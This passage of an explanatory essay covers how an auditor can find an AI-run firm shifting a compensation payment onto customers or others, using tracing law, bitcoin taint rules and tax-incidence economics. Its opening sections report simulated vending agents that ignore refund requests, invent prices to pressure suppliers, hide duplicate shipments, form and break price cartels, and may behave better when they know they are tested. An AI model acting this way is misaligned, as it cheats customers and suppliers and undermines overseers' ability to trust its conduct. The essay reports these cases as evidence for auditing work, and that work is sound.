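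Over six Arena games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing costs, since it saw no clear penalty. If the two models received similar complaints, ignoring them saved Opus 5 about $108 a game, or around 1 per cent of the $11,182 it averaged when it ran a machine without rivals. The saving hardly affected the model's score, but a customer with a faulty item and no reply lost the whole price. Two other models each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Claude Opus 4.7 paid none of them, and GPT-5.5 paid them all.

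Suppliers have lost money too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on three newer models that each ran a vending machine alone six times, then played four Arena games together. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 a soda and asked for $1.00, which the supplier refused. The model then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. xAI's Grok 4.7 told a supplier that another wholesaler sold it Coke at $2.45, when that wholesaler's price was $2.55.

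Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. An auditor needs that distinction to judge the agent but not to measure the loss, because a supplier who cuts its price after the agent's honest mistake loses just as much. The auditor should also check deliveries against invoices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had failed to charge for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol also kept selling stock it had promised to remove from sale. Of these cases, that is the closest to a loss through product quality.

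None of this was necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, leads the solo rankings with an average of $15,515, compared with $9,235 for Opus 5.5.

### Price floors that last a day

Agents in the Arena have also raised prices together. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 organised an agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied doing so.

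The games with Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 show how such agreements fail. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes one. The models knew they were writing to other AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost them $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 sold no water that night and cut its price to $2.14 the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the agreement first. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also reports the proposed minimum and the undercutting.

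TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the games, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. So these agreements are fragile, but customers don't necessarily gain much when one fails. At $2.14, they were still paying 64 cents above the bottle's cost, and nobody knows what the price would have been if the models had never discussed it.

Opus 5 also sold goods wholesale to its rivals and, according to Inc. Russia, offered them discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited it, threatening a price war if they refused. An auditor who looked only for messages between competitors about prices might miss this, because the condition was part of a supply deal.

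Collusion varies from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model formed fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deception. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model as a step back. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. An auditor therefore can't rule out one route because an earlier version of a firm's agent avoided it, or all seven because the agent avoids price-fixing.

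### Has an agent paid refunds and fixed prices at once?

An agent would most closely resemble the parcel firm if, in the same game, it paid the people it had harmed and raised prices for everyone. Opus 5 did this at least once, since it paid $8.54 in refunds and took part in a cartel in all six of its games. However, an agent could recover that amount without a cartel.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a better candidate, since it paid $655 and proposed the $2.15 floor. But the $655 is a total over several games, and the reports don't give the amount it refunded in the game with the floor. GPT-5.5 comes closest, because it refunded every customer who asked and also took part in price cartels. It must therefore have paid any refunds that customers requested during the games in which it was helping to keep prices up.

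Even then, there is no sign that GPT-5.5 joined the cartels because of the refunds. A firm benefits from higher prices whether or not it owes anyone money, and Opus 4.7 had paid no refunds to recover. Testing whether compensation causes an agent to raise prices would require running the same model many times in two versions of the game, only one of which enforces a duty to pay refunds, and comparing its prices, supplier terms and treatment of other claimants. The published Vending-Bench results contain no such comparison. Andon Labs puts the cost of a solo year with GPT-6 Sol at $104 in fees, so six runs of each version would cost only about $1,250.

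### When competition closes the price route

An agent that raises its price recovers nothing if its customers leave. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which five firms, each run by a language model, sell the same product to 50 consumers for 365 days. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 for each unit it orders and $2 a day in overheads. Each day it chooses a price and an order quantity. Each consumer sees a limited number of firms and buys from the cheapest of them. They ran each setting three times.

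When consumers could compare three firms, 87 per cent of the firms run by Google's Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67 per cent of those run by GPT 5.4. They had undercut one another until they were selling below cost. In the Gemini market, the surviving firm ended up charging 3.42 times cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and they charged 1.94 times cost on average.

Karten and colleagues then told some of the firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. This reduced bankruptcies when each consumer saw only one firm. When consumers could compare all five, more than 65 per cent of firms still failed, even when every firm had the instruction. Customers who compare prices probably make it just as hard for a firm to charge a few extra cents to cover a compensation payment. An auditor who finds such a market should spend more time on the other six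 routes. But she should check prices again if rivals close, because a surviving firm may raise them long after it paid the victims.

Earlier pricing programs, which learned by trial and error, kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. Karten and colleagues describe the undercutting by language models as the opposite problem. The difference from the Arena may come partly from the rules, since Arena agents can email each other and these firms could only set prices and order stock. Three runs per setting are too few to say much about any one model.

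The second simulation tests deception about quality. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and one deceptive agent runs several of the sellers under different names and describes poor cars as good. When a name's approval rating drops below 30 per cent, the agent retires it and opens a new one that starts at 80 per cent. The agent took less than 5 per cent of sales revenue when it ran three of the twelve sellers, and between 10 and 17 per cent when it ran nine. The experimenters assigned it this role, so the results don't indicate how often an agent would choose to cheat. But they give the auditor reason to ask for every name an agent has traded under, because the worst ratings may belong to names it no longer uses.

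### Comparing decisions before and after the obligation

Auditors can't fully investigate seven routes for every firm, but they can shorten the list by looking for decisions that changed when the agent learned it would have to pay. These changes may come well before the first payment, since an agent that expects a bill can raise its prices in advance.

For each route she needs a measure that doesn't rise and fall with the volume of business: the price per parcel, the number of late deliveries per thousand, the share of claims that the firm paid, the hours its vans spent in public bays. She compares each measure before and after the date, using the same months of the year so that she doesn't mistake the Christmas rush for a change of policy. She keeps the measures that moved in the owner's favour around the date at the top of the list and moves the rest to the bottom. She doesn't remove any,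 because sometimes an agent recovers money by leaving a decision unchanged. For example, if fuel became cheaper and the agent didn't lower its price as it normally would, the price record would show no change.

A lump-sum payment, unlike the parcel agent's payment of 4.8 cents a parcel, gives a firm no reason to change anything if it is already as profitable as it can be. But agents miss opportunities to make money. Opus 5.5 made about $6,300 less than GPT-6 Astra in the same game, and an agent that far behind might start looking for the missing profit when it has to pay compensation.

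A change that coincides with the payment may have another cause, so the usual check is to look at what similar firms did. If other carriers raised their prices by 1 cent in the same month, 2 of the parcel firm's 3 cents remain unexplained. The Arena games show how this check can fail. If the agent had proposed a price floor to the other carriers, their higher prices would also be its doing, and subtracting their increase would hide part of its effect. The auditor should therefore read the agent's messages to rivals before comparing prices. She should also find out whether the firm switched its agent to a new model that month, because the swings in behavior between Claude versions suggest that a different model could by itself explain a change in prices or refunds.

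An AI agent often leaves a written record of its reasoning and notes, which a human manager doesn't. Opus 5's record included its reason for ignoring refund emails, and Grok 4.7's included its policy on duplicate shipments. The auditor can't take a stated motive at face value, since Andon Labs found that models rationalise bad behaviour to themselves. Dates are stronger evidence. If the plan to leave the yard in the parcel agent's notes is dated before anyone considered the night schedule, the payment to the households didn't prompt it, although the other drivers' lost time would still count as a loss.

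In the example, the three changes stand out because they all fall in the month of the payment. If the firm still carries 500,000 parcels a year, they bring in $15,000, $5,000 and $4,000 a year, which add up to the $24,000 that the households receive. This match doesn't prove that the agent made the changes to cover the payment, or that there are no others. An auditor who stops there could miss other changes, because an agent that gains from every dollar it takes from people outside its monitored set has no reason to stop once it has covered the payment. She still has to ask for the supplier contracts, the delivery times, the unanswered claims and the insurance policy.

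If the firm has kept the agent's software and the data it worked from, she can also rerun the month without the obligation to pay the households. She would need several runs with the obligation and several without, because the same model can decide differently each time. If the agent moves the vans just as often in both sets, the payment probably wasn't the cause. But the agent may notice that it is in a test and behave better than it did at work. The Vending-Bench models knew they were in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks nobody has yet shown that models understand the difference between a game and real life as people do.

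## What payment records can and cannot show

The match between the parcel agent's gains and its payment proves little, so an auditor might try flow tracing, which means following particular sums through accounts from source to recipient. Courts and investigators use it to recover stolen or misused funds, and much of the method also applies to a firm run by an agent.

### From ledgers to a running balance

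The auditor first collects statements for every account the firm or its agent controls, the card processor's list of customer payments, the firm's own books, and the agent's log of the payments it ordered. She then matches transfers. A sum that leaves one account should appear in another at about the same time, less any fee. Some entries take work to match, since a single daily deposit from the card processor may combine payments for a thousand parcels. If she can find only one side of a transfer, the other may be in an account she hasn't seen.

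Next she works out the balance of each account after every entry, because nobody can trace money through an account that has run empty. In *Vaughan & Ors v Barlow Clowes International Ltd & Ors* (1991), Lord Justice Woolf of the English Court of Appeal explained that investors whose money was in a fund before it ran out have no claim on money that others paid in afterwards.

Sometimes the entries match so closely that the auditor needs nothing more. The Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Banco Cafetero Panama* (1986), a case about drug money, gives the example of an account that holds $100 from a drug sale. The account's owner deposits a $175 cheque from his car insurer and pays a $175 repair bill the next day. A court could reasonably conclude that the insurance money paid for the repairs and that the $100 is still in the account. But the judge expected few real accounts to be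 this simple. In a busy account, the auditor needs a rule for deciding whose money each withdrawal contained.

### Rules for mixed money

English courts have long used the rule from Clayton's Case (1816) that the money first paid into an account is presumed to be the first drawn out. Clayton had an account at a bank run as a partnership. One of the partners, Devaynes, died in 1809, and the bank failed the following year. Clayton wanted Devaynes's estate to pay him the balance he had held when Devaynes died. He argued that his later withdrawals had used up only his later deposits, so the old balance was still owed to him. The judge, Sir William Grant, presumed instead that the withdrawals had used up the oldest deposits first, which meant Clayton had already withdrawn the old balance.

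First in, first out is simple, but its result can depend on dates that mean very little. In the 1991 case, the Court of Appeal had to divide what was left of Barlow Clowes International, which had taken more than £100 million from some 11,000 investors and misused much of it. Under first in, first out, the early investors' money would have been treated as spent first, and a fairly small group of later investors might have received most of what remained. Some investors counted as late only because a financial adviser had waited to send in several clients' money together. Woolf quoted the American judge Learned Hand, who had called the rule "a test which has no relation whatever to the justice of the case".

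The Court of Appeal considered two alternatives. Under the first, pro rata sharing, each withdrawal reduces everyone's share in proportion to what they had in the account just before it. Woolf thought this would probably be the fairest method, but recalculating thousands of shares at every withdrawal would have cost far too much. The court instead chose the second, which ignored the dates and divided the remaining assets in proportion to what each investor was owed.

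Courts are stricter when the person who mixed the money was supposed to be looking after it. In Re Hallett's Estate (1880), a solicitor put money belonging to a client and a trust into his own bank account, then spent part of the balance. The court presumed that he had spent his own money first, which left enough to repay both in full. In Re Oatway (1903), a solicitor bought shares with money from a mixed account and then squandered the rest. The same presumption would have let his estate keep the shares, so the court did not let the estate claim that he had bought them with his own money.

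In *Obligation and Property in Tracing Claims*, Whayman (2018) explains what follows if both cases are right. Suppose a trustee mixes £5,000 of trust money with £5,000 of her own. She invests £2,000, wastes £4,000, invests another £2,000 and wastes the last £2,000. The trust's beneficiary can claim both investments, choosing the transactions that suit him best. The trustee can't defeat the claim even with evidence that she used her own money for an investment. Whayman concludes that these presumptions are rules of law, since a rule of evidence could be rebutted by proof of what happened.

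The presumption from Re Hallett has a limit, known as the lowest intermediate balance. The Second Circuit explained that if $100 of drug money goes into an account, $100 of the account can count as drug money as long as the balance never drops below $100. So if the balance drops to $30 and later deposits raise it to $500, only $30 is still traceable.

The American court let the government choose between two opposite assumptions. The government could treat the drug money as the last to leave the account and seize the balance, or as the first to leave and seize a withdrawal. The judge accepted that in most cases nobody could know which was true. One side therefore had to bear the risk of unclear evidence, and Congress had put that risk on the person claiming the money, once the government had shown probable cause.

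Whichever rule an investigator uses, she has to state it and apply it consistently. In 2024 a fraud victim, D'Aloia, tried to show that some of his stolen cryptocurrency had reached a wallet at the crypto exchange Bitkub. Stewarts' *High Court confirms viability of tracing and other claims against crypto exchanges* says the court was willing to accept methods other than first in, first out, but couldn't tell which method his expert had used. Cooley's *D’Aloia v. Persons Unknown & Others* reports that the judge found the expert's evidence "chaotic and, ultimately, contradictory", and the claim failed.

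### Tracing stolen bitcoin

Bitcoin has these problems too, even though its public ledger, the blockchain, records every transaction. One transaction can combine several earlier receipts and pay the total out to several recipients, so researchers still need a rule to link the money going in with the money coming out. They call the stolen portion of the money taint.

Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson (2019), in *Tendrils of Crime*, describe a wallet with three stolen bitcoins and seven new ones. Under the poison rule, every coin spent from the wallet counts as stolen. Under the haircut rule, the counterpart of pro rata sharing, every coin counts as 30 per cent stolen. They applied both rules to a couple of major thefts from 2014 and found that by 2017 the taint had reached more than 90 per cent of active wallets. Taint spread this widely is of little use to the victims. If about 9 per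 cent of all bitcoins have been stolen at some time, recovering them in this way would be much like taxing every user 9 per cent.

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues prefer first in, first out, which they take from Clayton's Case. *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) illustrates it with a transaction that takes in 7 bitcoins and then 3. The 7 go to the first recipient, and the 3 make up the rest of what that recipient is due. The total taint stays the same however often the coins change hands, and an investigator can trace it both backwards and forwards. But the order is a convention, and *Analysis of Cryptocurrency Transactions from a Network Perspective* (2020) cautions that it may be inaccurate in some cases.

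The public ledger also has gaps. *Bitcoin Redux* (Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) reports that many exchanges don't give their customers actual bitcoins. An investigator would need the exchange's private books to follow what those customers own.

### Four answers for one payment

Suppose the auditor applies these rules to the parcel firm, which uses one account, initially empty, for all the sums in dispute. The account first receives $15,000 in extra revenue from the price rise. The owner then transfers in the $28,000 he saved through the night schedule, which brings the balance to $43,000. The agent pays the households $24,000 from the account.

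Under first in, first out, the payment uses up the whole $15,000 from the price rise and $9,000 of the night-schedule money. Under pro rata sharing, the price rise supplied 15/43 of the balance, so it financed 15/43 of the payment:

$24,000 × $15,000 / $43,000 = $8,372

Under last in, first out, the whole payment comes from the night-schedule money and none from the price rise. The presumption from Re Hallett would give the same answer if the auditor treated the $15,000 as money held for customers, because the owner's $28,000 would be spent first. Under the poison rule, the whole $24,000 is tainted, as is anything else the firm pays from the account, including its fuel bill.

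| Rule | Part of the $24,000 traced to the price rise | The same, if the $28,000 had arrived first | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Pro rata (haircut) | $8,372 | $8,372 | $15,000 |
| Last in, first out | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Poison | $24,000 | $24,000 | $15,000 |

The agent controls the order of the deposits, so it can choose the result under two of these rules. It can get around all four by opening a second account, which costs almost nothing. If it puts the night-schedule money in one account and the price money in the other, then pays the households from the first, even the poison rule traces none of the payment to customers, although they are still $15,000 poorer.

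Tracing can also make a payment appear to have shifted costs when it didn't. In the lump-sum alternative, the owner's saving funds the payment, but that saving is money the firm didn't spend, so there may be no matching deposit. Customers pay the firm about $3 million a year, and the $24,000 would probably come from an account containing almost entirely their money. Most of these rules would then attribute the payment to customers, although none of them paid more than before.

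### Whose money it was and who ended up poorer

Tracing attributes a payment to a source. Cost shifting depends on what would have happened otherwise, so the auditor has to compare the actual price with the price in the owner-pays baseline:

customers' loss = (actual price − baseline price) × parcels sent

The loss is $15,000 if the price would otherwise have stayed at $6, and zero if fuel costs would have raised it by 3 cents anyway. The bank statements could be identical in both cases.

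In English law, a claimant tracing her money has to link it to a specific asset. Courts reject what Whayman calls "swollen assets" tracing, in which she shows only that the recipient is richer than he would have been. The requirement is sensible when a court is deciding who owns a yacht, but an auditor looking for cost shifting wants to know who is richer or poorer overall, and tracing wasn't designed to show that.

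Backwards tracing comes a little closer to identifying cost shifting. Suppose a trustee buys a car on credit and pays off the loan with trust money. The trust money left the account after the car arrived, so it can't have bought the car in the ordinary sense. Under a 2015 Privy Council decision, a claimant can still trace the money into the car if she shows that the purchase and the loss to the trust were co-ordinated. Whayman thinks this is a test of what the trustee intended. The parcel agent could similarly have paid the households from an overdraft and repaid the bank with money from the price rise. A dated plan connecting the payments to the price rise would be better evidence of cost shifting than any rule about the order of deposits.

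Economists who study foreign aid face a similar difficulty. Money is fungible (interchangeable), so a payment from one source frees funds from another. A donor can trace every dollar of its grant to a finished school and still not know whether the government would have built the school anyway. If it would have, the grant in effect paid for whatever the government did with the money it saved.

Researchers therefore look at how a government's total spending in a sector changes when it receives aid for that sector. If a dollar of aid for schools raises spending on schools by a dollar, the aid has not displaced any of the government's own spending. If spending on schools stays the same, the government has moved a dollar of its own money elsewhere.

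The results vary by country. In *Is Foreign Aid Fungible? The Case of Indonesia* (1990), Howard Pack and Janet Rothenberg Pack found that Indonesia mostly spent aid on the purposes donors intended. Three years later, they found substantial diversion in the Dominican Republic. In *Public financing of health in developing countries* (2010), Lu and colleagues compared many countries from 1995 to 2006 and estimated that each dollar of health aid to a government reduced its own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) found that this result did not hold after they removed outliers and unreliable data.

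Some of the disagreement comes from bookkeeping. Suppose a government spends $10 million of its own money on health, and a donor spends $2 million running clinics there outside the government's budget. A researcher who assumes that the $10 million includes the aid will subtract the $2 million and conclude that the government spent only $8 million of its own, although it cut nothing. In *Is Foreign Aid Fungible? Evidence from the Education and Health Sectors* (2013), Van de Sijpe separated aid that passes through the budget from aid that doesn't. He used technical cooperation to represent aid outside the budget and found that it displaced little, if any, government spending on health and education.

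These studies compare many countries or many years, while the auditor has one firm and perhaps one price rise. Governments also aren't profit-seeking firms, so she can't use the estimates to work out how much of the $24,000 the agent recovered. But the estimates suggest that she shouldn't assume it recovered all of the money or none of it. Some governments didn't change their own spending when aid arrived, and a firm may likewise pay its victims without recovering anything.

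### What tracing does establish

The auditor still needs to trace the payment, first to confirm that it arrived. The agent's log may list 40 transfers of $600, but some could have bounced or gone to tenants who have moved away. The agent could also have recorded a payment as made when it had only scheduled it. Statements from the households' banks would show whether the money arrived, and if she can't get all 40, she can check a sample.

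An investigator can follow the compensation after it is paid to see whether the firm took any of it back, for instance through a new fee. The fee might go to a different company with the same owner, so she needs the ledgers for every account the owner controls. She should also check whether a household had to share its payment with an intermediary, such as a claims agent working for the firm.

Tracing can also show whether the agent used money that belonged to someone else. Suppose the parcel firm collects cash on delivery for online shops and keeps it in a separate account until it pays them. If the agent took the $24,000 from that account, the shops have a complaint even if the price of a parcel never changed. The legal rules fit this case well, because the shops had a claim to the money before the agent spent it. Customers have no such claim to the extra 3 cents once they have paid it.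 If the firm puts the money back before the shops notice, they may lose nothing, but while it was missing they bore the risk that the firm would fail.

### The records that agent payments leave

Software agents were making ordinary purchases in 2026, such as flights and subscription renewals, without a person approving each one. A legal alert on Mondaq describes the rules that applied in the United States, where the outcome of a dispute mostly depended on whether the user had authorised the payment.

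Under the federal rules for electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a transfer is presumed authorised if the consumer gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent then did something she hadn't intended. A credit card charge is authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. Commercial payments and wire transfers fall under state law, where a payment order generally binds the customer if the bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

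Visa and Mastercard had also issued rules or guidance for payments by agents. Visa required a company that offers such payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. The alert advises firms to keep a retrievable record of what the user reviewed and approved, when, and on what conditions, and to pause for confirmation before unusual or high-risk payments.

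If the parcel agent paid the households through such a system, the auditor could see from the records who had authorised the payments, what limits the owner had set and when each transfer went out. If the agent's authority covered "compensation, funded by a charge of 4.8 cents a parcel", the records would also show that the owner had approved a charge on every parcel. They wouldn't show whether any customer would have paid less without that charge, because the rules don't require that comparison.

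The wider law of agency has a similar limit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from a standard legal account that usually involves three parties: the agent, the person it acts for, and the third parties it deals with. Drivers who can't find a free loading bay are not among those third parties, because they have no dealings with the parcel agent. Desai and Riedl want developers to build duties of loyalty into AI agents. This would protect users from an agent that secretly served someone else, but an agent loyal to the parcel firm's owner would still have a reason to stop renting the yard.

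Payment records are least useful where the agent saved money by not doing something. A cancelled fire inspection requires no payment, so there is no instruction to verify or transaction to preserve. The auditor can still find some of these cases by listing the firm's regular payments in the year before the night schedule and checking which ones stopped. Here, she would find that the $5,000 in yard rent and the $4,000 in inspection fees had stopped, but she could not tell from the payments how much more likely a fire had become.

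This comparison works only if the firm was paying an outsider for the work. If the firm's own staff had done the inspections, the agent could have moved them to sorting parcels at the same wages, and every payment would look the same as the year before. She would have to ask for the inspection log to find that change.

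## Working out who bears a price change

The payment records show that the parcel firm paid the households, but not who ended up poorer as a result. Tax economists have long separated these two questions. Metcalf and Fullerton (2002), in *The Distribution of Tax Burdens*, distinguish a tax's statutory incidence (who must legally pay it) from its economic incidence (whose welfare falls). US law, for example, splits the payroll tax equally between employers and employees, but the standard view is that employees bear all of it, because employers make up for their half by paying lower wages. Working out who ends up poorer because of a charge or cost, whoever formally pays it, is called incidence analysis, and it also applies to a compensation payment, which can raise a firm's costs just as a tax does.

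US tariffs are a recent and much larger example. The government collected about $166 billion from some 330,000 importers under emergency powers, and the Supreme Court later ruled those tariffs unlawful. By 2 October 2026, the government had refunded more than three quarters of the money, all of it to importers, according to Money Talks News' *Importers Have Been Refunded Most of $166 Billion in Unlawful Tariffs*. Many shoppers had paid higher prices because of the tariffs, and NPR's *Businesses are getting tariff refunds. Why aren't consumers getting their cut?* (2026) warned that they may never get anything back. Some have sued retailers such as Costco and Amazon for a share. Mondaq's *What A “Mess”* reports that the parcel carriers DHL, FedEx and UPS have voluntarily announced or set up ways to pass their refunds on.

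The retailers can reply that they absorbed the tariffs by accepting thinner margins. To decide who is right, a court would need to know the pass-through, which is the share of a rise in unit cost that appears as a higher price. The auditor needs the same number for the parcel firm.

### Splitting 4.8 cents between the customers and the owner

The simplest case is a competitive market with many small sellers, none of which can influence the price. Suppose every seller has to pay a charge of t on each parcel. If the price is p, customers send D(p) parcels. Sellers keep only p − t from each one, so they are willing to carry S(p − t). The price settles where the two are equal:

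D(p) = S(p − t)

Now let t rise by a very small amount, and write ρ for the pass-through. For each cent added to t, customers pay ρ cents more, and sellers keep 1 − ρ cents less. If D′ and S′ are the slopes of demand and supply, the number of parcels customers want changes by D′ρ, and the number sellers offer changes by S′(ρ − 1). These must match, or the market would no longer balance:

D′ρ = S′(ρ − 1), and therefore ρ = S′ / (S′ − D′)

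Slopes depend on the units, so economists usually work with elasticities. The elasticity of demand, εD, is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply, εS, is the percentage by which sellers expand when they receive 1 per cent more. If the charge starts from zero, multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p/Q, where Q is the number of parcels, gives

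ρ = εS / (εS + εD)

Whichever side responds less to the price bears more of the charge. If customers have no alternative, εD is zero and they bear all of it. If sellers would carry the same number of parcels at any price, εS is zero and they bear all of it.

In the invented example, let the elasticity of supply be 3 and the elasticity of demand 1.8. Pass-through is 3 / (3 + 1.8) = 0.625. The payment to the households adds 4.8 cents to the cost of each parcel, so the price rises by 4.8 × 0.625 = 3 cents. On 500,000 parcels, the customers bear $15,000 of the $24,000 payment, and the owner bears the remaining $9,000.

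The split would be the same if the customers paid the compensation directly. Suppose the firm printed "neighbour compensation, 4.8 cents" on every bill and sent the proceeds to the households. Customers care about the total, so the firm would have to cut its own price by 1.8 cents, to $5.982, and each customer would still pay $6.03. Someone reading only the bills would think that customers paid all of the compensation under this arrangement and none of it when the firm pays the households itself, but customers bear $15,000 either way.

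The formula is exact only for very small charges, so it is worth checking how far off it is here. A rise of 3 cents is 0.5 per cent of $6, and with an elasticity of 1.8 it reduces the number of parcels by 0.9 per cent, or about 4,500. The 500,000 parcels in the example must be the number carried after the price rise, because 4.8 cents a parcel would otherwise not come to $24,000. Customers therefore also lose whatever they would have gained from the 4,500 parcels they no longer send. Some of those parcels were worth almost 3 cents more than the old price to the sender, and others were worth hardly more than the old price, so the average loss is about 1.5 cents each:

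½ × $0.03 × 4,500 = $67.50

The owner loses another $40.50 in the same way. The correction to the customers' $15,000 loss is less than half a per cent. An auditor can ignore this correction when a charge is this small compared with the price. If the charge were $3, she would have to allow for pass-through changing as the price rose.

### Why a lump sum is different

In the standard model, the lump-sum alternative described earlier would leave the price at $6. A firm chooses the price that earns it the most profit, and a fixed bill lowers the profit at every price by the same $24,000, so the best price stays the same. A payment per parcel makes each additional parcel less profitable, so the firm does better with a higher price and fewer parcels.

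In the competitive calculation, the owner therefore bears $24,000 a year if the payment is a lump sum and $9,000 if it is a charge on each parcel, a difference of $15,000.

The auditor should look at what the agreement does, not what the firm calls it. She can ask whether the households would receive more if the firm carried one more parcel. Some agreements call a payment fixed but recalculate it each year from the previous year's volume, so an extra parcel still costs the firm money later. A payment per parcel isn't suspicious in itself, though. If more parcels mean more vans at night, and so more noise, it makes sense for the payment to grow too.

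A lump sum generally doesn't change prices, but one exception is under cost-plus regulation, where a regulator lets a firm charge enough to cover its total costs and a set margin. The regulator would spread the $24,000 over 500,000 parcels and let the firm raise its price by the full 4.8 cents per parcel.

A fixed bill can also raise prices if it is larger than a firm's yearly profit, because the firm may close and the remaining firms can then charge more. The parcel firm has no such reason to close, because it would still keep $4,000 of its saving from the night schedule after paying the lump sum. But if a city made every carrier pay its neighbours, some small ones might close.

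A large bill can also prompt a firm to use pricing power it had left unused. Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, suggest that when firms collude without an explicit agreement, a tax may change how hard they compete by lowering their profits. A lump sum also lowers profits, so it could have a similar effect.

### Firms that set their own prices

The competitive formula assumes that every seller owes the charge, but only the parcel firm owes the households anything, and in a perfectly competitive market it could not raise its price alone. The calculation above in effect treats the firm as the whole market, yet assumes it sets its price as many small competing carriers would. A firm that can raise its price by 3 cents and keep most of its customers has some market power, so the calculation has to change.

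Weyl and Fabinger extend the theory to such firms. A monopolist carries parcels up to the point where the revenue from one more equals the cost of one more, including the charge. Their formula for its pass-through is

ρ = 1 / (1 + (εD − 1)/εS + 1/εms)

Here εS describes how quickly the firm's cost of one more parcel rises with volume. The new term, 1/εms, depends on how sharply the demand curve bends. It is 1 if demand is linear, 0 if demand falls exponentially as the price rises, and −1/εD if the elasticity of demand is the same at every price. With the parcel firm's elasticities of 1.8 and 3, the answer differs greatly between the three shapes.

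| Shape of the demand curve | 1/εms | Pass-through | Price rise from a 4.8-cent charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.44 | 2.1 cents |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.79 | 3.8 cents |
| Constant elasticity | −0.56 | 1.41 | 6.8 cents |

In the last row the price rises by more than the charge, which can't happen in the competitive model. The reason is clearest when every parcel costs the firm the same amount to carry. A monopolist facing a constant elasticity of 1.8 earns most by charging 1.8/0.8 = 2.25 times its cost, so each extra cent of cost adds 2.25 cents to the price. An auditor who assumes that customers can lose at most the $24,000 that the households received could greatly underestimate their losses.

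The shape of the demand curve is hard to observe because it depends on how customers would respond to prices the firm has never charged. Weyl and Fabinger, who are less pessimistic about this than most economists, suggest inferring it from the kind of product. If a product saves everyone about the same amount of money, people will value it similarly and pass-through will be lower. Pass-through will be higher for a niche product that a few people value enormously. Ordinary parcel delivery is probably closer to the first kind, but that is a guess, and it still leaves a wide range of possible pass-through rates.

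Market power also changes what the owner loses. In the competitive case, the two sides share the $24,000 between them, apart from the small correction. A monopolist bears the whole charge itself, and its customers' loss comes on top. To see why, suppose the parcel firm is a monopolist and its demand curve happens to produce the same 3-cent rise. At the most profitable price, the margin on a parcel is $6/1.8 = $3.33. The price rise brings in $15,000 from the parcels the firm still carries, but it loses the margin on 4,500 others:

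$3.33 × 4,500 = $15,000

The two amounts cancel, so the owner is about $24,000 poorer, the same as with a lump sum. The customers also lose $15,000, which nobody gains. Most real firms fall between the two cases, and their owners recover part of the payment.

This makes the customers' loss weaker evidence of the owner's motive. If the parcel firm had little competition, charging by the parcel would have hurt its customers without saving the owner anything, so the agent may have chosen it by mistake. Even a mistaken choice would break the constraint that no one be left worse off.

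### Burdens that reach workers and investors

The owner may not bear all of the $9,000 that the competitive formula assigns to him. "Sellers" in that formula covers everyone on the supply side, including the drivers, the depot's landlord and any lenders to the firm. If the owner responds to lower profits by giving smaller pay rises, the drivers bear part of his share.

In a 1962 article that Metcalf and Fullerton take as the start of modern incidence analysis, the economist Arnold Harberger showed how a tax can burden people who don't owe it. He considered a tax on capital in the corporate sector. Investors respond by moving money out of corporations and into businesses that don't owe the tax. This lowers returns in those businesses, and investors stop moving money when after-tax returns are the same everywhere. Someone whose only investment is a farm therefore earns a lower return too.

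A tax on corporate capital can raise or lower wages. If corporations use a lot of labour, a shrinking corporate sector puts many people out of work, and the rest of the economy hires them only at lower pay. But if corporations can easily replace machines with people, the tax makes them want more workers. Benzarti (2024), in *Tax Incidence Anomalies*, notes that in Harberger's theory workers can bear anything from less than zero to more than 100 per cent of a tax on capital, depending on the elasticities. With the values Harberger thought plausible, owners of capital as a whole, not just shareholders, bore roughly all of it.

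Some later theorists reached other answers. If capital in the taxed sector can't move, the burden may stay where it first fell. This is more likely with a depot, which is hard to move, than with vans, which the owner can sell.

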